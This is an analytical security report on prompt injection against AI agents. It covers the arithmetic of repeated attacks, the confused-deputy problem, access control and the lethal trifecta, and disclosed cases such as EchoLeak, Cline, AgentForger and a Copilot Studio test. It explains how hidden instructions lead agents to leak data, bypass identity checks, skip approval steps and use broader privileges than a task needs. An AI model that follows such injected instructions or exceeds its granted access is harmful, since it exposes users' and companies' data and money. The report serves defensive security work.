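Older benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. AgentDojo, released in 2024, combined 97 everyday tasks for agents, such as managing email and booking travel, with attacks to make 629 test cases. Many later studies used it, and developers are familiar with its attacks. OpenAI's own older test used known attacks hidden in the output of connected services. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions of the models, four models, including one from several versions earlier, scored between 0.998 and 1.000 out of 1 on that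 test. OpenAI dropped it the following month because recent models had saturated it. GPT-Red's stronger attacks still got past the July version of Sol about once in 27 attempts, so a company that saw only the older test's scores might wrongly conclude that the problem was over.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

An outside sender can write to the office assistant more than once. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, it has a probability 1 − *p* of failing. If the attempts are independent, the probability that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

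1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows the formula's results for that rate and for three of OpenAI's figures.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (Sol, indirect) | 31.9% | 97.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Almost 100% |
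| 0.21% (Astra, indirect) | 2.1% | 19.0% | 87.8% |
| 0.01% (Astra, direct) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give a 79% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and success would be almost certain in 200. In Anthropic's test of the graphical interface, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards. In the remaining scenarios, every attempt failed.

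The US AI Safety Institute at NIST found the same pattern in January 2025 when it tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, while the formula would have predicted almost 100%.

An average success rate isn't enough to predict how often repeated attacks will succeed, because it hides differences between tasks. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are immune to an attack and the attack succeeds 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but the average chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on the same task is about 43%, not the 63% it would be if every task had a 1% rate. In the extreme case, the attack always succeeds on one task in 100 and never on the rest. The average is again 1%, but repeating the attack on the same task adds nothing. An attacker who can move between tasks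 would still find the weak one eventually.

Repetition can also be less useful when the attempts are too similar. A model that has just resisted a piece of text will probably resist it again, although models usually have some randomness in their output. Repeated attempts can also attract attention. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and advises developers to watch for failed tool calls as an early warning. If a developer blocks a sender after the third failure, the figure for 100 attempts no longer applies to that sender.

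Other effects favour the attacker. Attackers learn from their failures, and published research generally finds that those who adapt to a defence succeed more often than a fixed set of test attacks would suggest. An attacker can also send one message to thousands of people whose assistants run on the same model. If the message works on one assistant, it will probably work on many of the others, so the attack may cause no breaches or a great many at once. The formula does not account for this because it assumes that each assistant's outcome is independent of the others.

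### Can training make the failure rare enough?

David C and OpenAI do not directly contradict each other, because a flaw can be impossible to remove and still seldom cause a failure. They differ in emphasis, and the practical question is how much a developer should rely on the model's own resistance when deciding what an agent may do.

Training probably explains much of the difference in how often models follow injected instructions. One reason to think so is that models have improved greatly within a short time. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded about 18 times as often against Sol as against Astra, which came out only months later. DeepSeek's poor result in the US government test also supports this explanation. All these models process instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, so the basic design can't explain why some fail 12 times as often as others.

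But the size of the improvement depends on who chose the attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol's rate was only about three times Astra's. If attempts are independent, the 15-attempt figures imply rates of about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a ratio of 3.5. The two tests differ in their scenarios, safeguards and other ways, so some gap is unsurprising. But OpenAI had trained Astra with GPT-Red's help, while many of Gray Swan's attacks came from human competitors, so Astra may have become especially good at resisting the kind of attack that GPT-Red produces. If so, the threefold improvement is the better guide to how Astra would perform against unfamiliar attackers.

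Resistance also doesn't carry over reliably from one kind of work to another. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in the coding test, but the same model failed more than one time in six when it operated a graphical interface. A developer who had seen only the coding result would have had no reason to expect the other, which supports David C's view that a learned habit is different from a boundary.

New versions of a model can also be less resistant to attack than earlier ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted how readily the models refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreak resistance is a separate measure from resistance to prompt injection, but developers instil both through training. Either could weaken when a company retrains a model for other purposes, whereas updating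 a database doesn't make a parameterised query less reliable.

Attackers look for the inputs that cause failures and reuse them, so a failure rate of 0.21% is less reassuring here than it would be for most software faults, which occur more or less by chance. A model's resistance is enough on its own only in applications where an occasional successful attack does little harm, such as a translator with no access to anyone's mail. For more powerful agents, David C recommends that developers rely mainly on limits outside the model, which work the same way whatever the model has read.

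The argument that the flaw is inherent applies to models as companies build them today. ASIDE shows that researchers can change how a model represents data, and a future design might also restrict what data tokens can influence. That design would still have to let the assistant summarise a stranger's email and, when the employee asks, follow the to-do list in a shared file. No published design yet combines that flexibility with the kind of guarantee a parameterised query provides.

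## How does weak access control turn an injected instruction into a breach?

If an application can't reliably stop its model from following injected instructions, the harm depends on what the application lets the model do. Security engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed.

Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true story" of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates programmers' code into a form that a computer can run. This one kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

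Hardy argues that the code for debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user who ran it, and it couldn't specify which one a request relied on. Tymshare's engineers added a way for it to choose, so that a request for the billing file on the user's authority would fail. Hardy preferred a more thorough remedy called capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify a file and permit its use. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

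An office assistant with its own service account is in much the same position as the compiler. An employee who gets it to open the payroll folder is like the user who typed the name of the billing file. Tymshare's fix would work here too, because the assistant would request the folder with the employee's permissions and the file store would refuse. Hardy's attacker was the person running the program, but in an indirect injection that person is innocent and the attacker is someone else. If an outsider's email asks for the sales figures, the fix would not stop the assistant from retrieving them, because the employee is allowed to read them.

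*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the relevant design principles. They include least privilege, which the paper values partly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The paper notes that complete mediation depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. A file store receives only the assistant's access token, not the injected instruction that prompted the request, so it can check every access correctly and still carry out the attacker's request.

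An injected instruction can do no more than the agent's credentials and tools allow, and David C advises developers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that an injection that does little in an agent with narrow permissions could cause data theft or unauthorised system changes in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

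Developers can easily underestimate this limit. An agent with several tools has the combined permissions of all of them, and some permissions let their holder obtain more. If the employee can share a folder with outsiders, an assistant with all the employee's rights can share it too.

### Shared accounts and search indexes

A shared service account makes both forms of injection worse. It lets a hostile employee reach files they couldn't open themselves, and it lets an outside sender reach the whole company's files instead of one person's.

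Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it is a confused deputy. The request doesn't have to contain a trick, and the employee may not know that the data is restricted. Siu and colleagues reserve "confused deputy" for cases like this, where a genuine user lacks a permission that the agent has. David C also applies the term to injections by outsiders, which fits Hardy's broader idea of a program that misuses its authority for somebody else.

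Shared accounts also make a breach harder to investigate. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions a "principal" and treat it as the unit of accountability. If every employee's request reaches the file store under the assistant's name, the file store's log shows that the assistant read the payroll folder but not who asked it to. Only the application's own records could show who made the request, if its developer kept any.

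Retrieval can create the same problem even when the original files have correct permissions. To make documents searchable, software often uses an account with broad access to read them all and copy passages into an index. If the index doesn't record who may read each passage, a search returns the best matches regardless of who asked. The file store's permission check never runs because the passages come from the index. The passages may also enter the model's input before it makes any tool call, so other software has no call to refuse.

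This weakness mostly helps direct injection, because the person asking sees the answer. The only remaining barrier may be an instruction in the system prompt not to discuss salaries. An ordinary question about pay could bring up restricted passages with no injection at all. An outside sender can also benefit by planting text that leads the assistant to search for something confidential, but then needs a way to get the results out.

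### Permissions broader than the task

Extra permissions are common because they save work. A developer who gives an agent access to the whole home directory won't have to change the settings when the agent needs a second folder. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, lists that example along with mail-summarising tools that can also send and delete mail. It also describes how permissions build up over time, because new features bring requests for new access and nobody withdraws the old access when a feature is retired.

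Ordinary software had excess permissions before agents did. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that classed 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub as over-privileged. Both figures are second-hand and neither measures AI agents, but companies are connecting agents to systems where people already grant excess permissions.

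Agents use broad permissions even without prompting from an attacker. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could all do the job, three of which needed fewer privileges than the others. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that read only the calendar or with one that could search the whole workspace, including email and files.

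Six of the models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks while a lower-privilege one was still available. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Temporary errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool at the start in only 5 tasks, but did so in 35 after trying two lower-privilege tools that returned errors. An agent that searches a whole workspace to answer a calendar question brings unrelated messages into the model's input. Those messages may contain injected instructions or data that an attacker wants.

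Giving an assistant more permissions than it needs always worsens indirect injection, because an outsider who sends it a message containing hidden instructions gains from every extra permission. It worsens direct injection only when the assistant can do things the user may not. If the assistant has only the employee's own rights, a hostile employee gains nothing from the extra permissions.

### Permission checks left to the model

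A developer can restrict an agent by writing rules into the system prompt, for example by telling it to open payroll files only for the finance team. This makes the model responsible for authorisation, and both direct and indirect injection work by changing what the model does.

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested such rules on three small models with 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using a forbidden tool. The system prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. The models still chose a forbidden tool in 4.0%, 11.5% and 37.0% of tasks, compared with 48.5% to 68.5% without the list. The rate was zero when separate software removed the forbidden tools from the model's input and checked each call. The tests may overstate the failures, because Uppala required the models to pick a tool. The models are also old and small. Claude Haiku 4.5 was most likely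 to break the rule when the user claimed special authority, such as being the chief financial officer, which is also a familiar way of deceiving people.

Larger models make similar mistakes. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in April and May 2026 with pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contained the same request and differed only in one detail supplied by the surrounding software, such as whether a verified colleague or an unverified outsider had written a memo. The model was supposed to act in one scenario and refuse in the other.

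Without that detail, a model had no basis for telling the halves apart, and the ten models refused an average of only 40% of unauthorised requests. When the software labelled the source of each document and listed the permissions for the session, they refused 86%. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98%, but they also failed to carry out many legitimate requests. Grok 4.20 refused only 32%. An attacker can also write false permissions into a document. The models accepted a fake label or permission in 25 of 300 runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of the 15 false permissions it received.

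Good labels help, but many applications don't provide them. Siu and colleagues examined the code of OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects agents to chat services and tools, and of three related programs. All four used the sender's identity to decide whether a message could reach the agent, but none then gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of what that user was allowed to do. OpenClaw's security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator. This is reasonable for direct injection, since the only user has no reason to attack. Indirect injection is still possible, because the operator may ask the assistant to read a document written by a stranger.

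Some software that appears to control access still leaves the important decision to the model. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the specific values the model supplies. An agent with a tool for changing a merchant's bank account could therefore submit any correctly formatted account number. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code changed the merchant's bank account to an attacker's. The toolkits let developers add the missing check, so this risk is avoidable.

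### Tokens that outlast the task

If a single injected instruction gets an agent to reveal an access token, the attacker can often use the token from another computer, without the agent, for as long as it is valid. Making the model more resistant to injection afterwards does not invalidate a leaked token.

Long-lived tokens mainly worsen indirect injection, because an outsider who obtains one can use it to regain access later. They can also help a hostile user if the token belongs to a service account with broader permissions than the user's own. An employee gains little by extracting a token that carries only their own permissions, although it might still work after they leave the company.

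In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) describe a common arrangement in which the main agent receives one broad token and passes it unchanged to its tools and to any agents that help it. A leak from any of them then exposes everything the token covers. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents, but the weakness follows from how such tokens work. They also describe a partial safeguard in the Model Context Protocol's current rules, under which each token is valid for only one server. A thief therefore can't use a token for the mail server to open the file server.

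Keeping tokens out of the model's input prevents this kind of leak, but the agent can still misuse the access they provide. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that a compromised agent "doesn't need a secret to abuse an API" (the interface through which programs use a service). It can send a request to the software that holds the secret, which then makes the call.

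### Ways out and the lethal trifecta

An outside sender who gets the assistant to read a confidential file has gained nothing until the contents leave the company. Willison coined the name "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible:

- the agent can read private data;
- it takes in content that an attacker could have written;
- it can communicate with the outside world.

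The office assistant meets all three conditions because it reads the employee's files, reads mail from strangers and sends mail. Its designer might see these as ordinary features, and each is fairly safe without the others. If the assistant never sees a stranger's text, the stranger has no way to instruct it. If it has no private data, it has nothing worth stealing. If it can't send anything out, an injection may succeed, but the attacker still receives nothing.

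The outbound channel is often the hardest of the three to recognise. Removing the assistant's permission to send mail closes only the obvious channel. Willison considers the possible channels almost limitless, because any request to a web address can carry data in the address itself. A tool that fetches a web page can make such a request, as can a chat window that loads an image, and a link may do so if the user clicks it. An agent that appears only to read can therefore send data out if its outbound access is unrestricted.

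Between April 2023 and mid-2025, researchers reported thefts of this type against more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and several versions of Microsoft's Copilot. Willison writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left, which didn't require making the model immune to the injection. But a vendor can do this only for combinations of tools it knows about. A user who connects one company's mail tool to another's file tool may create the trifecta even if neither company made a mistake, and MCP makes such combinations easy.

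Open outbound channels matter much less for direct injection, because a hostile employee can read the data in the assistant's answer on the screen. The trifecta therefore best describes theft by outsiders. The underlying problem is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" for the task of letting a borrowed program work with data while preventing it from releasing the data.

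The trifecta doesn't cover attacks that destroy or change something. An assistant with no outbound channel could still delete a folder or alter an invoice on a stranger's instructions. McKerchar describes a broader version, the Agents Rule of Two, which replaces outside communication with any change outside the agent. Under that rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems, or it makes such changes. McKerchar concedes that useful agents tend to need all three, which makes them dangerous.

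### Ability to act and scope of access

What an agent can change is separate from how much data it can reach. The research firm Gartner (2026) warned in May that companies' agent projects are most likely to fail when the companies confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access. Gartner sorts agents into four levels of autonomy. An "observe" agent can only read, and shows its output only to the person who asked. An "advise" agent drafts or recommends, and a person carries out the action. At the third level, the agent acts after a person approves each action, and at the fourth, it acts by itself within set limits.

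These levels describe the ability to act, and a company can combine any of them with a wide or narrow scope. An assistant that can search every file in the company but only summarise them has a very wide scope and little ability to act, so an injection could make it disclose a great deal but not delete anything. If an assistant can edit and delete files but only within a single project, the same injection could ruin that project but not affect or reveal anything outside it.

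Gartner recommends limits on data access even for agents that only observe, such as the summarising assistant, which companies that look only at autonomy may regard as the safer of the two. Its definition of an observe-only agent also requires that the output reach only the person who asked. If the window that displays the summary loads images from arbitrary web addresses, this condition fails and the agent has an outbound channel, even though it has no permission to write to any company system.

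### The office assistant in numbers

Suppose the company gives the office assistant a service account that can read 40,000 files. The employee using the assistant is allowed to read 3,000 of these, and today's task, a report on one project, requires only 12 of those 3,000. The table compares three ways to set the assistant's access. It assumes the worst case, in which the model does whatever the outside attacker wants and the attacker can receive the results.

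| Assistant's access | Files it can read | Files a hostile employee gains | Files an outside sender can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 40,000 | 37,000 | 40,000 |
| Delegated access | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Task-limited access | 12 | 0 | 12 |

With the shared account, the hostile employee gains access to 37,000 files, because they could already read 3,000 of the 40,000. The outside sender starts with none and can reach all 40,000. Delegated access removes the employee's gain. It also cuts the outside sender's reach by more than nine-tenths, to 3,000 files, but those could still include years of contracts and correspondence. The outside sender's reach falls to 12 files only when access is limited to the task.

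These access limits work alongside the model's own resistance to injection. If 1% of the sender's attempts succeed and each success exposes every accessible file, the average exposure per attempt is 400 files with the shared account, 30 with delegated access and 0.12 with task-limited access. Moving from delegated to task-limited access cuts exposure 250-fold, compared with the 18-fold improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests. That reduction also doesn't depend on which attacks a tester chose. However, the comparison treats all files as equally valuable, and the 12 files for a project may be the ones a rival wants.

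If the company adds another 10,000 files, the shared account will probably cover them too, while the report will still need only 12. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated this effect in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked agent could perform all of them with a broad token, but only 1.5 on average when its permissions were limited to its assigned task. The simulation's design largely determined this result, so it illustrates how permissions limit an agent's actions but doesn't measure how often attackers take over agents.

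The task limit works only if the injected text can't influence it. If the model chooses the 12 files after reading the stranger's email, the email can affect which files it chooses. Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular and argues that the limits have to come from outside the model. In the example, the application could take the limits from the project folder the employee selected before the assistant opened any mail.

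### Why delegated access doesn't protect the user from outsiders

The two attackers' results in the table follow from the same rule:

attacker's gain = what the agent can reach − what the attacker could already reach

With delegated access, an agent can reach exactly what its user can. A user who injects instructions directly therefore gains no extra access. But an outsider with no access of their own can still use indirect injection to reach everything an innocent user can.

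The *SudoBench* tests show which requests an access check can refuse. If a user asks for something beyond their permissions, ordinary software can look up the user's rights and refuse without consulting the model. But Siu and colleagues conclude that "no access list can implement" the refusal when an unverified document asks for something the user is allowed to do. That refusal would require tracing the call to the content that caused it, and an access list records only who may do what.

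This kind of misuse is also hard to detect afterwards. Under delegated access, the file store's log shows the employee's account opening files that the employee is allowed to open. An unusual number of files or a strange time of day might attract attention, but no entry shows a permission violation.

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The outside sender would then gain nothing, because the assistant couldn't read any of the company's files while handling the sender's email. But it also couldn't look up the contract the email asks about, and the employee may have wanted an assistant for that kind of task.

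Delegated access protects against direct injection only when users have suitable permissions themselves. A shop's customer-service agent may need to issue refunds, which no customer has the right to do, so it has to act with the shop's authority. Delegated access can't stop a hostile customer from persuading the agent to issue an excessive refund. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer decide whether an agent may issue refunds at all, but Mellafe Zuvic found that the toolkit's public code passes along whatever amount the model supplies without checking whether the customer should receive it. For an agent that issues refunds, protection has to come from limits on each action, such as a maximum refund, and both forms of injection can still trigger anything those limits permit.

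### What access control cannot stop

Even if an agent has only the permissions its task requires, those may be all an attacker needs. McKerchar writes that sandboxing, which confines a program to part of a computer, offers no protection against misuse of the tools and credentials the agent needs for its job. If the employee asks the office assistant to answer a customer's email using the 12 project files, the assistant must be able to read those files and write to that customer. An instruction hidden in the customer's email could get the assistant to include a confidential price from one of the files in its reply. The employee has approved both the file and the recipient.

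Siu and colleagues give an example in which the agent's action looks correct. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients for a recipe, and the recipe website contains an instruction to use a particular one of the user's saved payment methods. The assistant needs permission to pay, and paying is part of the task. Siu and colleagues still consider this a violation, because only the user should choose the payment method. Yet their formal definition of a secure action allows the agent to follow an instruction from an untrusted source as long as the action serves the user's goal, so it appears to allow this payment. Without this exception, the assistant couldn't follow the recipe's instructions at all. An access-control system can enforce only explicit rules, and it is hard to write one that lets a web page determine the ingredients but not the payment method.

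Some attacks work through the agent's answer alone. Mellafe Zuvic's proposed check examines tool calls but doesn't restrict the text an agent returns to its user. An access-control system would not have flagged the screening tools that followed hidden instructions in résumés. Gartner notes a related danger with agents that only advise. People tend to trust automated advice, so an inaccurate recommendation can shape a decision that a person formally makes.

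A false summary can also let an attacker use permissions that the assistant never had. For example, an assistant may only have permission to read mail, but a stranger's email can lead it to report in its morning summary that a regular supplier has changed its bank details. The employee then updates the details and pays the next invoice to the stranger, using their own login and payment authority.

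## What do the disclosed cases show?

A researcher who finds a security flaw usually tells the vendor privately and waits for a fix before publishing. Many flaws then get a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score reflects how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how much damage could follow, but not how often anyone has exploited it.

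Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow (a business-software company) and Cline (which makes a coding agent) have each confirmed and fixed a flaw that let outsiders misuse an AI agent or assistant. Anthropic, however, had not patched a flaw in its browser extension when researchers published the flaw in July 2026. The clearest example of a user exceeding their rights comes from a test the security company Tenable ran on an agent it had built itself.

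### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot does much the same work as the office assistant. It can draw on a user's emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The EchoLeak attack (CVE-2025-32711) used indirect prompt injection through retrieval. The instructions arrived in an email from outside, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. Copilot searches for passages that might help with a user's question, and the researchers found that a sender could make a hostile email more likely to turn up in those searches.

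The attack worked without Copilot having excessive permissions. Microsoft had built Copilot to respect each user's access rights, and the attacker wanted data that the user was entitled to read. But once the stranger's email and the private data were both in the model's input, nothing reliably stopped the email from affecting what happened to the data. The researchers called this an "LLM scope violation". In their view, an "underprivileged email" should not influence privileged data.

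The attack also had to send the data out. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* explains that it combined prompt injection with an older kind of flaw, a way around the content security policy, which tells a browser which addresses a page may load content from. EchoLeak therefore met all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta, in a product whose permissions followed the usual advice about delegated access.

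Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that an attacker could have obtained chat histories, documents and SharePoint content. SOC Prime describes the data as stolen from the model's context, so one successful attack would probably have exposed only what Copilot had retrieved for that conversation, not everything the user could open. The flaw still received a CVSS score of 9.3.

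Field Effect reports no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak outside research. Attacks could still have gone unnoticed, because to a customer the theft would have looked like Copilot reading files for someone entitled to see them. Microsoft runs the service and could examine its records more closely than a customer could.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it in June. Customers had nothing to install. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, which reproduces the CVE record, lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, so no old copies remained in use. Microsoft also offered optional settings that stop Copilot from processing external emails or emails with sensitivity labels. SOC Prime warns that these settings can make Copilot less useful, since it can't help users answer external emails it doesn't process.

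Microsoft's record puts EchoLeak in the general category of injection flaws, whose full name refers to a failure to neutralise "special elements". That description fits SQL injection better than an attack by email, because any sentence in an email might act as an instruction.

### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline's coding agent has a command-line version that programmers install from npm, a public registry of software packages. In December 2025, Cline added an automated workflow to its GitHub repository that used Claude to sort incoming issues, which are bug reports and questions about the software. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an attacker could have put instructions for the model in an issue's title.

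Under NIST's test, this was indirect injection, because the agent was working for Cline's developers and a third party opened the issue. Someone could argue that it was direct because the third party was submitting a request for the agent to handle. The résumé example is ambiguous in the same way, and it is also indirect under NIST's test.

Cline had limited the agent's GitHub permissions, which looked fairly harmless on their own. The workflow could read the source code but not change it, and could write only to issues. However, Cline had also let the agent run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and the workflow shared temporary storage with another workflow that published new releases overnight. An attacker who took over the first workflow could use the shared storage to interfere with the second, which had access to the credentials for publishing Cline's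 software.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about the report until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, 39 days later. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Cline concluded that it had finished after a management page showed no active tokens. The exposed token did not appear on that page and still worked.

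On 17 February someone used the token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool. Its only change from the previous version was that it also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent software whose code Siu and colleagues examined. A corrected version came out about eight hours later, according to OSV's copy of Cline's security advisory (*GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*). The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

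The damage was small. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found that nobody had accessed user data. It also found no other unauthorised releases from the period of exposure. But many companies would want to approve agent software before it is installed on their machines, and the person with the token could have published malicious code just as easily.

This was an attack on real users, and the misuse of the token is well documented, but any role prompt injection played is inferred. Cline doesn't explain how the third party got the token. The vulnerable workflow was one possible route, and it is more plausible because Cline credits Khan with identifying signs of compromise in the overnight workflow.

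By the time Cline published its post-mortem, it had made several changes, all concerning access. It removed the AI workflows and says that any future automation will be read-only with no shell access. In the post-mortem, Cline compares giving the model a shell while it handles untrusted input to "giving every GitHub user shell access". It also stopped using the shared storage in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific workflow run and piece of source code. Staff who replace a credential must now test that the old one no longer works. Cline was also setting up a formal process for handling vulnerability reports and working with outside firms to audit its build and release systems. It did not propose to make the model better at spotting hostile issues.

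### The July 2026 disclosures

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, describes four pieces of research published within about ten days in July, each showing a different way to attack AI agents. One concerned Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read and operate web pages using the accounts the user is signed in to. The company Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could make Claude act without the user's knowledge.

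Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. It would start any of them in response to a click on a particular element on Anthropic's website, without checking that a person had made the click. The attack started by simulating that click. To do this, the attacker first had to get a malicious extension onto the victim's browser, with permission to run code on that website.

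By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 (high) in that mode and 9.6 (critical) if the user had switched on "Act without asking". These scores are for unauthorised reading, and to steal the contents an attacker would also need to get them out of Claude's panel.

The Hacker News (2026) describes a demonstration by Manifold but no attacks on users. The publication also examined the code and confirmed that the flaw was still present in the version available on 14 July, when there was no patch, CVE entry or public advisory. Manifold had reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix".

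That earlier report concerned ClaudeBleed, a flaw that the security company LayerX had found in April. It let another extension give Claude any instruction. Anthropic responded by limiting outside requests to the nine fixed tasks, so by July an attacker could choose among them but could no longer write the prompt. This limit holds however persuasive the attacker is, and The Hacker News calls it a real improvement.

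It also makes the July flaw hard to classify. Manifold uses OWASP's categories to call it indirect prompt injection, but Anthropic wrote the prompts, and the attacker forged only the user's decision to run one of them. Manifold found that the attack worked whether the extension used Opus, Sonnet or Fable. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would have been vulnerable, because the request appeared to come from the user.

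Code that the attacker ran started the task in the Claude for Chrome case, so the July disclosures are less uniform than some summaries suggest. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a digest from a company that sells AI security testing, attributes all four attacks to "content the agent read, not code the attacker ran". The wider problem continued after July. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome.

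Another flaw that became public that summer allowed a single manipulated link to create a new AI agent under an employee's account in OpenAI's Workspace Agents. The security company Zenity found the flaw, named it AgentForger, and compared it to cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link or page makes a signed-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

The forged agent had the employee's identity and could use the apps the employee had already connected. It also skipped the approval steps meant to protect sensitive actions, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. It checked the attacker's messages for new orders every five minutes and emailed back the results, so the attacker wouldn't have needed to trick the employee again. Anything those apps could reach was at risk for as long as the agent kept running.

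AgentForger combines a forged request with something close to indirect injection. The agent followed instructions in the attacker's emails because the attacker had set it up to do so, not because it mistook data for instructions. The more important failure came earlier, when the service accepted the new agent as the employee's own.

Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that Zenity told OpenAI about the flaw on 4 June, and that OpenAI accepted the findings within a day and fixed the flaw on 8 June. Townsend and The Decoder both describe a discovery by researchers, not an attack on a customer.

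Adversa AI's digest also includes a more typical indirect injection. The security company Intezer found that hidden text on a web page could get Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, to change its own settings and start an attacker-controlled MCP server with the developer's privileges. Kiro could edit the file that listed its tools, so restricting the tools in that file would not have contained a hijacked agent. Amazon has fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-10591).

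### A customer who could read other customers' records

Published cases in which direct injection exposed someone else's data are harder to find. In December 2025 Tenable demonstrated one with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets businesses build agents without writing code. Tenable built a travel-booking agent that could take and manage bookings without human help, and connected it to a SharePoint file of fictional customers and their credit card details.

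In this test, Tenable's researchers acted as a customer using the ordinary chat. With a few simple prompts, they got the agent to show them other customers' card details and to reduce the price of a trip to $0. A real business could have leaked its customers' data and lost the price of a holiday.

Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* blames the risk on overly broad permissions and ambiguous actions. The agent was supposed to check each customer's identity, but the prompts bypassed that check, and the agent's connection to the file covered everyone's records. The agent also needed to change bookings, but nothing outside the model stopped it from changing the price as well. In both cases, the business relied on the model to apply a rule that the underlying system didn't enforce.

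Delegated access would have protected other customers' card details, but it would not have prevented the free holiday. That would have required a separate limit on what the agent could change, as with a shop's agent that issues refunds.

The attack affected nobody outside Tenable's test environment, and Microsoft had no faulty product version to patch. Each business that builds an agent is responsible for the fix, and Petri recommends tighter access controls and keeping sensitive data separate. Tenable also chose the permissions it exploited. The test shows that such an agent is easy to build and abuse, but not that any travel company has built one. The similar attacks on Vendy, which ran an actual vending machine, make the result more believable.

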